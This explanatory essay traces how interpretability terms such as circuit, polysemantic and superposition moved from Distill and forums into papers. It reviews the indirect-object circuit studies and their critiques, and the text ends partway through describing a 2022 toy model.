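# How interpretability terms moved from blog posts and chat into machine-learning papers

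## The terms, the places where they spread, and the basic concepts

Interpretability research studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, began as an attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a network, much as a programmer might work back from a compiled program to readable source code. Many people now use the name for any study of a model's internals. Researchers in this branch share terms such as *features*, *circuits*, *superposition*, *polysemantic* and *monosemantic* neurons, and *steering vectors*. Much of this vocabulary spread through web essays, forum posts and chat groups between 2020 and 2023, before it became common in conference papers.

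*Feature Visualization* (2017), a web article about picturing what a network responds to, notes that interpretability had no standardized terminology. It gives the example of attribution, the study of which parts of an input caused a given response. Attribution had gone by several names, including "feature visualization".

### Neurons, directions and weights

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each made of neurons. Each neuron outputs a single number, called its activation. The list of a layer's activations for one input is its activation vector. Real layers have many neurons. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) deals with vectors of perhaps 512 numbers from the image classifier InceptionV1, but two neurons are enough to show the arithmetic.

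Suppose a photograph makes the first of two neurons output 3 and the second output 4. Its activation vector is (3, 4), which can be drawn as an arrow going three steps across and four up. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons, such as 0.6 of the first plus 0.8 of the second. Along that direction, the photograph scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. A second photograph, with activation vector (5, 0), has an arrow of the same length but scores only 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3, because its arrow isn't aligned with that direction. A single neuron is also a direction, with a weight of 1 on that neuron and 0 on the other. Along the first neuron, the photographs score 3 and 5, so their order reverses. A researcher's conclusions about the layer can therefore depend on which direction they choose.

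A weight is the strength of a connection between two neurons. A neuron in the next layer multiplies each output it receives by the weight on that connection and adds up the results. With weights of 2 and −1, the first photograph gives 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2, and the second gives 2 × 5 − 1 × 0 = 10. If the sum is negative, as with an activation vector of (1, 4), a neuron in a network like InceptionV1 outputs zero. Real networks usually also add a constant to the sum. Activations change with every input, but the weights stay fixed after training.

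*Feature Visualization* reports that random directions often seemed interpretable, though less often than the directions of single neurons. Some single neurons responded to several different things. Unit 55 in one of InceptionV1's later layers, for example, responded to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. A more recent tool for finding useful directions is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned set.

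### "Zoom In" and the journal Distill

In March 2020 six researchers at OpenAI (Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata, Ludwig Schubert, Gabriel Goh, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter) published the essay that gave much of the vocabulary its first printed definitions. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed to study networks as biologists had studied cells once they had microscopes, neuron by neuron and even weight by weight. They set out three "speculative claims":

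- **Features.** Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they correspond to directions. Examples from InceptionV1 are a curve, a wheel or a floppy ear.
- **Circuits.** Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study rigorously. A circuit might build a car detector out of a wheel detector and a window detector.
- **Universality.** Analogous features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks.

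The support for these claims was uneven. The essay gives seven arguments that certain neurons detect curves. In one test, the researchers rotated an image and saw one neuron stop firing as the neuron for the next orientation started. In another, they set the weights by hand and largely reproduced the original behaviour. Their evidence for universality, which they called anecdotal, was a couple of low-level features that appeared in several vision models.

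Olah and colleagues acknowledged that their claims might prove false, but they saw value in stating a strong position. They compared the claims to three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, two of which survive in modern biology and one of which was badly wrong. They meant the claims both to describe what networks are like and to recommend a useful way of thinking about them. A recommendation can be good even if the description is wrong, which makes it harder to say what would refute a concept such as "feature".

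The essay ends with a glossary of thirteen terms, some new and some merely uncommon. It includes "circuit", "direction", "feature", "representation" and "polysemantic", which describes something that responds to several unrelated things. The example of "polysemantic" is again unit 55, the cat-and-car neuron from 2017, and the glossary gives "pure" as the opposite. "Monosemantic" and "superposition" have no entries, although the body of the essay uses "superposition" for a car detector whose signal the next layer spreads over neurons that mostly detect dogs.

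Readers could take part by joining an open channel on Slack, a group-chat service. Some people had heard the ideas earlier, since Olah had presented them in a 2019 keynote at VISxAI, a workshop on visualization and AI, and in talks at several research institutes. A term may therefore be older than the first text it appeared in.

The essay appeared in Distill, a web journal for machine learning that began in 2017. Distill says it reviewed articles in three stages. An editor first assessed the article, which took one to four weeks, and outside reviewers then took one to three months. After publication, there was an open period in which any reader could raise concerns. Reviews of published articles were public. The journal also reserved the right to run invited pieces without peer review if it marked them.

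"Zoom In" was part of a "thread", a looser format that collected short articles and commentary on one topic. Distill told readers to treat the Circuits thread as early-stage exploratory research. Authors already in the thread decided which further articles to admit, and an uninvolved editor stepped in only if those authors disagreed. Two of the essay's authors, Olah and Carter, were also editors of the journal, although its rules barred editors from handling their own papers. Distill can therefore fairly be called peer-reviewed, but it is less certain that the Circuits thread can.

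### Publication after Distill

Distill announced a one-year hiatus in July 2021, which has since become indefinite (Distill, 2021). The editors, all volunteers, were burnt out. They had also come to think that most papers would be better self-published, because informal comments from colleagues are often quicker and more useful than a journal's reviews.

Several members of the Circuits group had by then moved to the AI company Anthropic, and from December 2021 they published on their own website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. According to its home page, Anthropic's researchers would previously have submitted such work to Distill. The site holds long papers, exercises, short notes and periodic updates, and the authors ask readers to trust some of these more than others. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), for example, ask readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a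 lab meeting. The practice continued in 2025, when Olah, Turner and Conerly extended the word superposition from activations to weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, which they label an informal note.

Some self-published work still received outside scrutiny. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) invited outside researchers to comment on *Toy Models of Superposition* and printed the replies under the article. People at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reported reproducing some of the main results. Tom McGrath of DeepMind also solved a small case exactly and found a type of solution that the team had not expected. Conference reviewers seldom rerun experiments, so in this respect the article was tested harder than many accepted papers. But the team chose whom to invite, and the replications used very small networks trained on artificial data, so they could not show that superposition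 occurs in the language models people actually use.

LessWrong and the Alignment Forum are discussion sites where many participants worry about risks from advanced AI. Posts there need no peer review, but readers criticize them in the comments. For example, Lee Sharkey, who had posted early results on sparse autoencoders, wrote that objections from two readers had made him a bit less confident in the way he generated his test data. When a LessWrong post shared the essay *Zoom In* in 2020, one commenter raised a question central to the essay's approach by asking whether Conway's Game of Life is interpretable. The game is a grid of squares that switch on and off by simple rules. Anyone can predict a single square, but predicting the whole grid takes a great deal of computation.

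Chat groups on Slack and Discord had no review at all, and an outsider can recover little of what people wrote in them.

The general machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and the computational linguistics conference ACL, accept papers only after peer review. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of interpretability research on language models, reports that until mid-2023 most mechanistic work appeared on blogs and forums, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops. ACL had opened a conference track for interpretability in 2020, but it served an older community with its own aims.

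Newcomers in those years had to gather the vocabulary from many places. Neel Nanda says he wrote *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* because the field had a lot of jargon, often scattered across papers that were not written as introductions.

### Where the six terms came from

The table gives the earliest known use of each term in roughly its present sense, except for "feature", where it gives an early example of general use. The last column names one early paper in the formal literature. Of these papers, Saphra and Wiegreffe cite Wang and colleagues (2023) for circuits and Mu and Andreas (2020) for the observation that one neuron can respond to unrelated concepts. A third, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), reports examples of both monosemantic neurons and superposition in full language models. Erhan and colleagues used "feature" in the title of a 2009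 technical report, and Yosinski and colleagues used it in the title of a 2014 conference paper.

| Term | Earliest known use | Where the term spread | Early conference or journal paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | Erhan and colleagues, 2009, or earlier | Academic papers | Yosinski and colleagues, 2014 |
| Circuit | Olah and colleagues, 2020 | Distill, Transformer Circuits Thread | Wang and colleagues, 2023 |
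| Polysemantic | Olah and colleagues, 2020 | Distill, Transformer Circuits Thread | Mu and Andreas, 2020 |
| Superposition | Arora and colleagues, 2016 | Distill, Transformer Circuits Thread | *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, 2023 |
| Monosemantic | Elhage and colleagues, 2022 | Transformer Circuits Thread | *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, 2023 |
| Steering vector | Subramani and colleagues, 2022 | LessWrong, Alignment Forum | Subramani and colleagues, 2022 |

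"Forum-born" fits some of these terms better than others, and it fits "steering vector" least. The academic paper *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (Subramani, Suresh and Peters, 2022) defined the term as a vector that makes the language model GPT-2 produce a chosen sentence when added to the model's activations. Forum writers adopted the term in 2023.

The term "superposition" has an even longer academic history. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016), Arora, Li and colleagues studied word vectors, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. They argued that the vector for "tie" is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors for its separate meanings (an article of clothing, a drawn match, a physical act), and called this sum a linear superposition. Elhage and colleagues say this paper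 is the earliest reference they know of to superposition in artificial neural networks. Arora and colleagues also call words with one meaning "monosemous", so the contrast between one meaning and several was applied to words before anyone applied it to neurons.

Feature is an ordinary machine-learning term, but the claim attached to it in 2020 was new. The remaining terms, circuit, polysemantic and monosemantic, seem to have become common through an online journal and a company's website. Judging by these dates, none of the six terms began in a forum post. Forums and chat groups matter in this history mainly as places where people picked up the terms and passed them on.

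### Two questions about the shared vocabulary

Olah and colleagues observed that the dispute over whether networks contain meaningful features was hard to pin down, partly because people had no clear way to distinguish "an object detector" from a detector for a texture that merely accompanies the object. Shared terms might have helped researchers work together by fixing this problem, but they might also have hidden disagreements if different groups used the same word for different things. This has happened to the field's name, "mechanistic interpretability". Saphra and Wiegreffe count four meanings, ranging from a strict technical one that requires claims about causes to a loose one that covers all interpretability research.

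The other question is whether the terms carried untested assumptions about networks into the wider field. Under the first claim of "Zoom In", saying that a network has a dog feature assumes that some direction in a layer stands for dogs. Elhage and colleagues warn that such talk implicitly makes strong claims about how networks represent things, and that the idea of features as directions "isn't a trivial claim". Both papers presented their ideas as hypotheses. A later author could easily adopt "feature" or "superposition" without stating the hypothesis, and a reader new to the field would then mistake a conjecture for an established fact. Finding out how often this happened requires looking at how the people who borrowed each term treated the claim behind it, and in particular whether they tested it.

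## Circuit: from weights between neurons to subgraphs found by intervention

The researchers who borrowed the term *circuit* also redefined it, and others have since tested what they found. In the glossary of "Zoom In", Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of a neural network. A graph is a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges), and a subgraph is a part of one. The nodes here are neurons or directions. An edge joins any two nodes in adjacent layers and carries the weight between them.

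If a node is a direction, the weight on its edge is a weighted sum of the weights of the neurons that make it up. Suppose two neurons connect to a neuron in the next layer with weights of 2 and −1. The direction made of 0.6 of the first and 0.8 of the second connects to it with a weight of 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4. A researcher can calculate this without running the network on any images.

Taken literally, the glossary's definition of a circuit would cover any handful of neurons in neighbouring layers, even if they perform no function together. The body of the essay describes circuits more narrowly, as tightly linked features, often fewer than a dozen, whose weights amount to a meaningful algorithm.

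Some of this vocabulary came from biology. According to the glossary, the idea of a "circuit motif", a pattern that recurs across many circuits, comes from systems biology, where certain patterns recur in networks of genes that regulate one another. Several of the essay's methods for studying single neurons, such as recording responses to artificial images, are classic methods in visual neuroscience. Olah and colleagues also borrowed a standard of evidence from the natural sciences, arguing that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights.

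### The curve detectors

Their main example was a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each neuron responds to curves at a particular angle, with a radius of about 60 pixels, and together they cover every orientation. They get most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers.

InceptionV1 applies the same weights at every position in an image, so the connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. Olah and colleagues plotted the 5-by-5 grid between an early curve detector and a later one of the same orientation. The positive weights formed a curve, and the weights around it were slightly negative or zero. The later neuron therefore adds up evidence for short pieces of curve along a longer one. Early detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same curve, so they suppress the later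 neuron. The whole pattern of weights rotates with the later neuron's orientation.

Even this example was somewhat simplified. The 5 by 5 grid is the product of the weights of two successive steps, and it leaves out the operation between them that sets negative values to zero. The researchers also omitted many smaller weights whose role they didn't understand.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) checked the explanation by building the circuit from scratch. They set the weights of an artificial network by hand, using the algorithm they had read from InceptionV1. The artificial neurons responded to synthetic curves much as InceptionV1's did, across a range of radii and orientations. This is good evidence that the algorithm can detect curves, but weaker evidence that the omitted weights do nothing, because they might matter for images unlike the synthetic ones.

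A second example in "Zoom In" spans four layers. Two mirrored pathways, one for dog heads facing left and one for those facing right, suppress each other and then join in neurons that respond to both. A footnote mentions that parts of a head also influence the final neurons through more direct pathways outside these two. The researchers therefore had some choice in where to draw the circuit's boundary.

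Reading weights in this way only works if the neurons at both ends make sense. Olah's 2020 slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, give two steps for reverse-engineering a network, neither of them easy: understand all the neurons correctly, then understand the weights connecting them. The curve detectors were a favourable case because, as the companion article *Curve Detectors* argues, they have no meaningful secondary function. Polysemantic neurons are much harder, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, one weight stands for 25 possible connections.

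### From images to text

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) applied the approach to language models. These models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. At each token, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which every layer adds to. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Blocks of ordinary neurons, called MLP layers, process each token separately. At the end, the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit.

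In this setting, the word "circuit" acquired a narrower use, for two parts of a single attention head. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) illustrates them with the text "Aunt Sally ... Aunt". The query-key (QK) circuit determines which token the head attends to, here the one that followed the earlier "Aunt". The output-value (OV) circuit determines what the head copies from that token, and so raises the score of "Sally". Heads that continue a repeated pattern like this are called induction heads. They depend on heads in an earlier layer that record, for each token, which token came before it.

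Both QK and OV circuits are products of weight matrices, so a researcher can still read them directly from the trained model. But how much a head attends to each token depends on the text, so a researcher can no longer tell from the weights alone which tokens will exchange information, the way one could tell which parts of an image would excite a curve detector. Edges were also no longer limited to adjacent layers. Each layer adds to the residual stream without erasing it, so a head in layer 9 can use what a head in layer 2 wrote, and later studies drew edges between any two layers.

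### The indirect-object study

The study that did most to establish the newer meaning was *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and the University of California, Berkeley. It appeared at ICLR in 2023. The researchers studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They generated such sentences from 15 templates, and the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

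They defined a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour, such as completing these sentences. Its nodes were attention heads, and its edges were interactions between heads. They called this definition coarser than the one from 2020, in which nodes were features.

The researchers found these interactions with a method they called path patching. They ran the model on a normal sentence, but replaced what one head sent to a chosen destination with what it would have sent for a sentence containing three unrelated names. The rest of the model ran as usual. If the score of "Mary" fell sharply relative to "John", the connection mattered. They worked backwards from the output, first finding the heads that affected the answer directly and then the heads that affected those.

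The result was a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes. Its main line has three steps:

1. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, with help from induction heads.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) steer later heads away from the repeated name.
3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The other classes include negative name mover heads, which lower the right answer's score, perhaps to stop the model from being overconfident. The most surprising class was the backup name mover heads, which took over when the researchers disabled all the ordinary name movers at once, so the gap between the two names' scores fell by only 5%.

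This discovery made it harder to say when a circuit was finished, so Wang and colleagues proposed three tests. In each test, they disabled heads by mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. This removes information about the particular names in the original sentence but keeps what all such sentences share, such as their grammar.

**Faithfulness** measures how closely the circuit matches the whole model's performance when everything outside the circuit is disabled. In the full model, the logit for the right name was 3.56 higher than the logit for the wrong one. The circuit's margin was 0.46 smaller, or 87% of the full model's.

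**Completeness** asks whether the circuit and the model remain alike when both lose the same heads. They should not if the model has a spare mechanism that the researchers missed. The two stayed close when the researchers removed heads at random or one class at a time. But when a search program chose heads to make the difference as large as possible, it reached 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original lead. (That this figure matches the faithfulness score is a coincidence.)

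**Minimality** means that every head contributes. Removing any one head changed the score by at least 1% of the model's original lead, once the researchers had removed a suitable set of other heads. The effect was small for some heads.

Faithfulness alone is a weak test of a circuit. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model, with a gap of only 0.1, but it was easier to prove incomplete.

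The study also predicted that if the model relies on spotting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should confuse it. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23%. With a control sentence that repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these examples without the circuit. They left the MLP layers running throughout. Disabling all of these layers after the first left the model unable to do the task, so the 26 heads don't complete the sentences by themselves.

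### Automated circuit discovery

Finding such a circuit by hand took a great deal of patching. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, a NeurIPS paper, automated that part of the work with an algorithm called ACDC. The researcher first chooses a task, a set of prompts, a matching set of "corrupted" prompts in which the task is absent, and a threshold. The algorithm then works as follows:

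1. It starts with the complete graph of the model, including every connection between heads and MLP layers.
2. It goes to the node nearest the output and takes one of the edges leading into it.
3. It cuts that edge provisionally, by replacing the value that passes along it with the value from a corrupted prompt.
4. It measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.
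5. If the cut has increased the divergence by less than the threshold, the edge stays out for good. Otherwise the algorithm puts it back.
6. It repeats this for every edge into the node, and then for every other node, moving back towards the input.

Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and the cuts so far have produced a divergence of 0.20. The algorithm removes an edge if doing so raises the divergence to 0.23, but keeps it if the divergence would rise to 0.30. It measures each increase from the current graph's divergence, so small increases can add up, and the order in which it tries the edges can affect the result.

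ACDC's best-known result is on a different task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. On the indirect-object task, one run kept nine heads, all among the 26, but missed the negative name movers. With a much lower threshold, ACDC kept 443 of 32,923 edges and found the negative heads, along with some heads that the original study had not reported.

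It is hard to tell whether those extra heads are mistakes by the algorithm or omissions in the original study. Conmy and colleagues evaluated ACDC against circuits that people had found, and warned that those circuits were not a fully reliable standard. They also found the algorithm sensitive to the choice of corrupted prompts and of the measure in step 4.

In 2020 an edge was a weight between neurons, which anyone could look up and which was the same for every image. By 2023 an edge belonged to a circuit if cutting it changed the model's output on a chosen set of prompts. The newer definition is more informative about behaviour, since a large weight may make no difference to a given task. But whether an edge qualifies depends on the prompts, the value that replaces the original when the edge is cut, and how the change is measured.

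Researchers did not always distinguish the two meanings. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who are careful about terminology, describe circuits as groups of components that closely replicate a model's performance on a narrow task, and cite both "Zoom In" and the indirect-object study for this description. It fits the indirect-object study much better than "Zoom In".

### Do these subgraphs deserve the name?

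Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the assumption behind the newer meaning into something they could test. The circuit hypothesis, as they put it, is that language models carry out their abilities through small subnetworks. From this they derived three strict tests:

- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outscore each other.
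- **Independence.** After the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to that of the full model.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to it.

They applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from tiny transformers that other researchers had compiled from a written program, so the correct circuit was known, and these passed everything. The other four came from trained models:

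| Circuit | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Both circuits from GPT-2 small, the only full language model in the set, failed all three tests. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the indirect-object circuit and about half from the greater-than circuit with little effect on how well either circuit matched the model.

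In an easier test, the same two circuits matched the full model significantly better than random subgraphs containing 90% of the model's edges. The original researchers had clearly found something real, even if they had chosen badly which parts of the model to include.

The strict tests also have weaknesses. In the first two, a circuit passes if the test detects no difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests would miss a real one. A pass is therefore less informative than a failure. Shi and colleagues also took their set-up from ACDC, which cuts edges using corrupted prompts. Wang and colleagues had instead replaced the outputs of whole heads with averages, so the indirect-object circuit failed under conditions it was not designed for.

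Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured how much such conditions matter. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had disabled components in the same way. They then used different methods to repeat the faithfulness test on the indirect-object circuit, which had scored 87% with the original method. When they cut edges instead of replacing whole heads, still at the token positions the circuit specifies, the typical score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. They found this worrying because cutting edges corresponds most closely to what Wang and colleagues had claimed. Disabling components at every token position lowered the scores.

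The score also depended on whether the researcher averaged before or after calculating percentages. In an invented example with two prompts, the right name leads by 4 and 1 in the full model and by 3 and 2 in the circuit. The average lead is 2.5 in both, so the circuit scores 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the leads first, which gave the lower score for their circuit too. Their circuit matched the model on average but differed from it on many individual sentences, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

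Miller and colleagues accept that some choices of method follow from the claim being tested. If a circuit is described as a set of edges, for example, the test should cut edges. They argue that other choices often have no correct answer, and illustrate this with a connection in one of the compiled transformers that carries only information about the position of each token. Replacing the connection's value with its value from another prompt changes nothing, because positions are the same in every prompt, so the connection seems unnecessary. Setting the value to zero destroys the position information, which makes the connection seem essential. Whether it belongs to the circuit depends on whether working out positions is part of the task.

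The indirect-object task has the same ambiguity. Mean ablation preserves the information that the next word should be a name, so it finds the parts that determine which name. A researcher who also wants the parts that make the model predict a name at all should set values to zero instead. The two methods would find different circuits, and both would be valid.

### Circuits in 2025 and 2026

Two newer lines of research change what goes into the graph. The first uses transcoders, which researchers train to replace a model's MLP layers with units that are meant to be easier to interpret. In an example from Sawant and Krejčí, one unit responds to Michael Jordan, another responds to sport, and together they activate a third for discussion of basketball. In 2025 Anthropic used such units as the nodes of what it calls attribution graphs, each of which covers a single prompt. The edges show how much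 each active unit contributes directly to later units and to the output, with the attention patterns held fixed. Researchers then prune the graph to its most important paths.

The nodes are features again, as in "Zoom In", rather than whole attention heads. But the graph describes a substitute for the model, so researchers still have to intervene in the original model to check that it works the same way. A graph for one prompt also may not hold for the next.

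In the second approach, also from 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. They then pruned these weight-sparse models to find the smallest part that could still do a given task, such as closing a quotation in code with the right kind of quotation mark. The resulting circuits were small enough for a person to follow individual connections, much as Olah and colleagues had done with the curve detectors. The models are small, and they take a lot of computation to train for what they can do. Their circuits show that a transformer can be built from simple parts, but ordinary transformers may not be built that way.

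The indirect-object circuit has become a standard reference. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task in GPT-2 small, partly so that its results can be compared with the published circuit. The circuit is now familiar enough that language models can describe it from memory, which means an AI system that appears to discover it may only be recalling it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the name mover and S-inhibition heads and wrongly credits the work to Anthropic.

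Current definitions often go beyond the evidence. Sawant and Krejčí describe circuits as smaller subnetworks responsible for specific behaviours, without mentioning prompts or methods. They also call universality, the idea that similar networks form similar circuits, a fundamental premise, and say that attempts to understand language models would be practically doomed without it. Olah and colleagues, who had only anecdotal evidence for it, had written that circuits research could survive if universality proved false.

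### What the word presupposes

Calling part of a network a circuit now usually implies that it is small, can be separated from the rest, and has a function. The evidence is best for small size. The indirect-object circuit has 1,041 edges in the version Conmy and colleagues used, about 3% of the model's edges, and Shi and colleagues showed that it could be even smaller. But the task is narrow and uses templated sentences, and the model is from 2019.

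The evidence for separability is weaker. Backup heads take over when the main ones fail, a targeted search found large differences between the circuit and the model, and both circuits from GPT-2 small failed the independence test. Larger or more accurately identified circuits might pass, but so far most clean separations come from compiled programs and very small transformers.

Path patching and the experiment with repeated names give good reason to think that certain heads in GPT-2 small help to choose between two names, but they don't show that this is what those heads are for. The induction heads in the circuit, for example, signal the position of the repeated name, whereas researchers had first identified such heads by their role in continuing repeated text. A head's function can therefore change with the task. Miller and colleagues also showed that which parts count as the circuit depends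 on the method. "The circuit for indirect objects" is shorthand for the parts that mattered on certain prompts when researchers disabled the others in a certain way.

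## Polysemanticity and superposition: an observation and its proposed explanation

Researchers observe *polysemanticity* when one neuron responds to unrelated things. *Superposition* is the hypothesis that this happens because a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, using overlapping directions. Researchers had noticed neurons with mixed responses well before "Zoom In" named them.

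### Mixed neurons before they had a name

In 2013, researchers usually interpreted a neuron by collecting the images that activated it most and looking for what those images had in common. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) did the same with random directions in activation space, using a network that read handwritten digits and the image classifier AlexNet. The images that scored highest along a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those that activated a single neuron most. They concluded that meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual neurons, but they had judged the images by eye. *Feature Visualization* later reported less extreme findings, which somewhat favoured single neurons.

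Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, came closer to describing polysemantic neurons. They noted that a neuron for the class "grocery store" has to respond both to rows of vegetables and to a shopfront, and called such neurons multifaceted. To study a neuron inside the network, they took the 1,000 images (out of 50,000) that activated it most, clustered them, and generated a synthetic image for each cluster.

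Some neurons in the later layers seemed to be "an amalgam of very different, high level concepts". One appeared to combine a scuba diver with a turtle. But the 15 images that activated it most also included whales and sharks, so Nguyen and colleagues suggested that it might be a "something underwater" neuron. Their clusters may also have been impure. They tried two other visualization methods, but neither settled the question. This problem has never been fully solved, because a neuron can look polysemantic when the observer has missed what its inputs share.

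In 2017, *Feature Visualization* used a different technique, generating several images for the same neuron at once and rewarding differences between them. The images for unit 55 showed its mixture of cats and cars. The article describes neurons like this as "strange mixtures of ideas" but doesn't give them a name. It concludes that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network.

### What "Zoom In" added

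The earliest known printed use of "polysemantic neurons" is in "Zoom In", though Olah may already have used the phrase in his talks.

Olah and colleagues also addressed the scuba-diver problem, at least for unit 55. They argued that the neuron does not respond to some subtle property common to cats and cars, because images generated to activate it show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars. Their glossary treats polysemantic neurons as a special case of multifaceted ones. A neuron that responds to dog heads facing left or right is multifaceted but not polysemantic, because both cases are dog heads.

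The essay's example of superposition is the car detector whose signal spreads over dog neurons in the next layer, even though that layer could have had its own car neuron. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so Olah and colleagues inferred that the mixing was useful and not just a failure to tell them apart. Sharing uses fewer neurons, and if cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture, later layers can still distinguish them.

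A footnote gives the geometry behind this. A space with *n* dimensions can have at most *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*.

In 2020, then, superposition meant spreading a feature over neurons that mostly do something else, and the presumed reason was to save space. The 2022 definition is that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The car circuit doesn't show this because it doesn't include a count of the layer's features. A layer could spread its car feature over dog neurons and still have fewer features than neurons.

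### Distributed representations and word senses

Neuroscientists and connectionists (researchers who model thinking with networks of simple units) had long talked of "distributed representations", in which many neurons together represent each thing. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, an informal note, argues that this phrase covers two different ideas. He borrows an example that Thorpe published in 1989, with neurons that are either on or off. Suppose a network has to represent four shapes in four colours, which makes 16 objects:

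- **A local code** uses 16 neurons, one for each coloured shape. It can represent any set of objects at once, such as a red circle and a blue square.
- **A compositional code** uses eight neurons, four for the shapes and four for the colours. A red triangle turns on two of them.
- **A dense code** uses only four neurons, because four on-off neurons have 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 patterns, one for each object. It can represent only one object at a time.

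Olah says the compositional and dense codes rely on competing strategies, composition and superposition, though people might call both codes distributed. A group of neurons can hold only as many features as it has neurons if the features can occur in any combination, but this limit grows exponentially with the number of neurons if only one feature ever occurs at a time. Real inputs usually fall between these two cases, with a few features present and most absent, which leaves some room for superposition.

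In earlier research on word vectors, Arora and colleagues described the vector for "tie" as a superposition of the vectors for its senses. They also proved, for a simplified model of how text is produced, that each sense's weight is its share of the word's occurrences. If "tie" meant clothing 300 times and a drawn match 100 times, its vector would be about 0.75 of the clothing vector plus 0.25 of the match vector.

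They tested this with artificial ambiguous words. They picked pairs of words at random, replaced both words in each pair with a single new one throughout Wikipedia, and trained vectors for the new words. With 1,000 pairs and a standard training method called GloVe, the average cosine similarity between the trained and predicted vectors was 0.91 (two vectors that point the same way have a similarity of 1). With 30,000 pairs, it fell to 0.77.

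Finding the senses of a real word is harder, since there are infinitely many ways to split one vector into a sum. Arora and colleagues used sparse coding, which searches for a shared set of vectors such that every word's vector is approximately a sum of a few of them. They found about 2,000 "atoms of discourse", each roughly a topic. Sparse coding can identify the clothing atom in "tie" because words like "shoe" and "jacket" share it. Researchers later used sparse autoencoders to apply the same principle to the activations of language models.

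The word vector for "tie" always contains all the word's senses, whichever one a sentence uses, whereas in superposition, as interpretability researchers now describe it, a network's activations combine only the features present in the current input. Elhage and colleagues describe the research on polysemantic neurons as running in parallel with the research on word vectors. The two had at least one link, since Gabriel Goh, who co-wrote "Zoom In", had earlier extended the idea of atoms to other kinds of vectors.

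### The toy model of 2022

Nobody has a full list of the features in a real network, so Elhage and colleagues built tiny networks for which they had chosen the features themselves. The input, *x*, is a list of *n* numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses this list into a shorter list, *h*, of *m* numbers, and then tries to recover the original:

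h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix *W* is the direction of one feature. Multiplying by *W* adds up the directions of the active features, each scaled by that feature's value. Multiplying by *W*ᵀ then gives each feature a score, which is the dot product of that sum with the feature's direction. The network adds a constant (the bias, *b*) to each score, and the ReLU function replaces any negative result with zero.

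Training adjusts *W* and *b* to make the following loss as small as possible:

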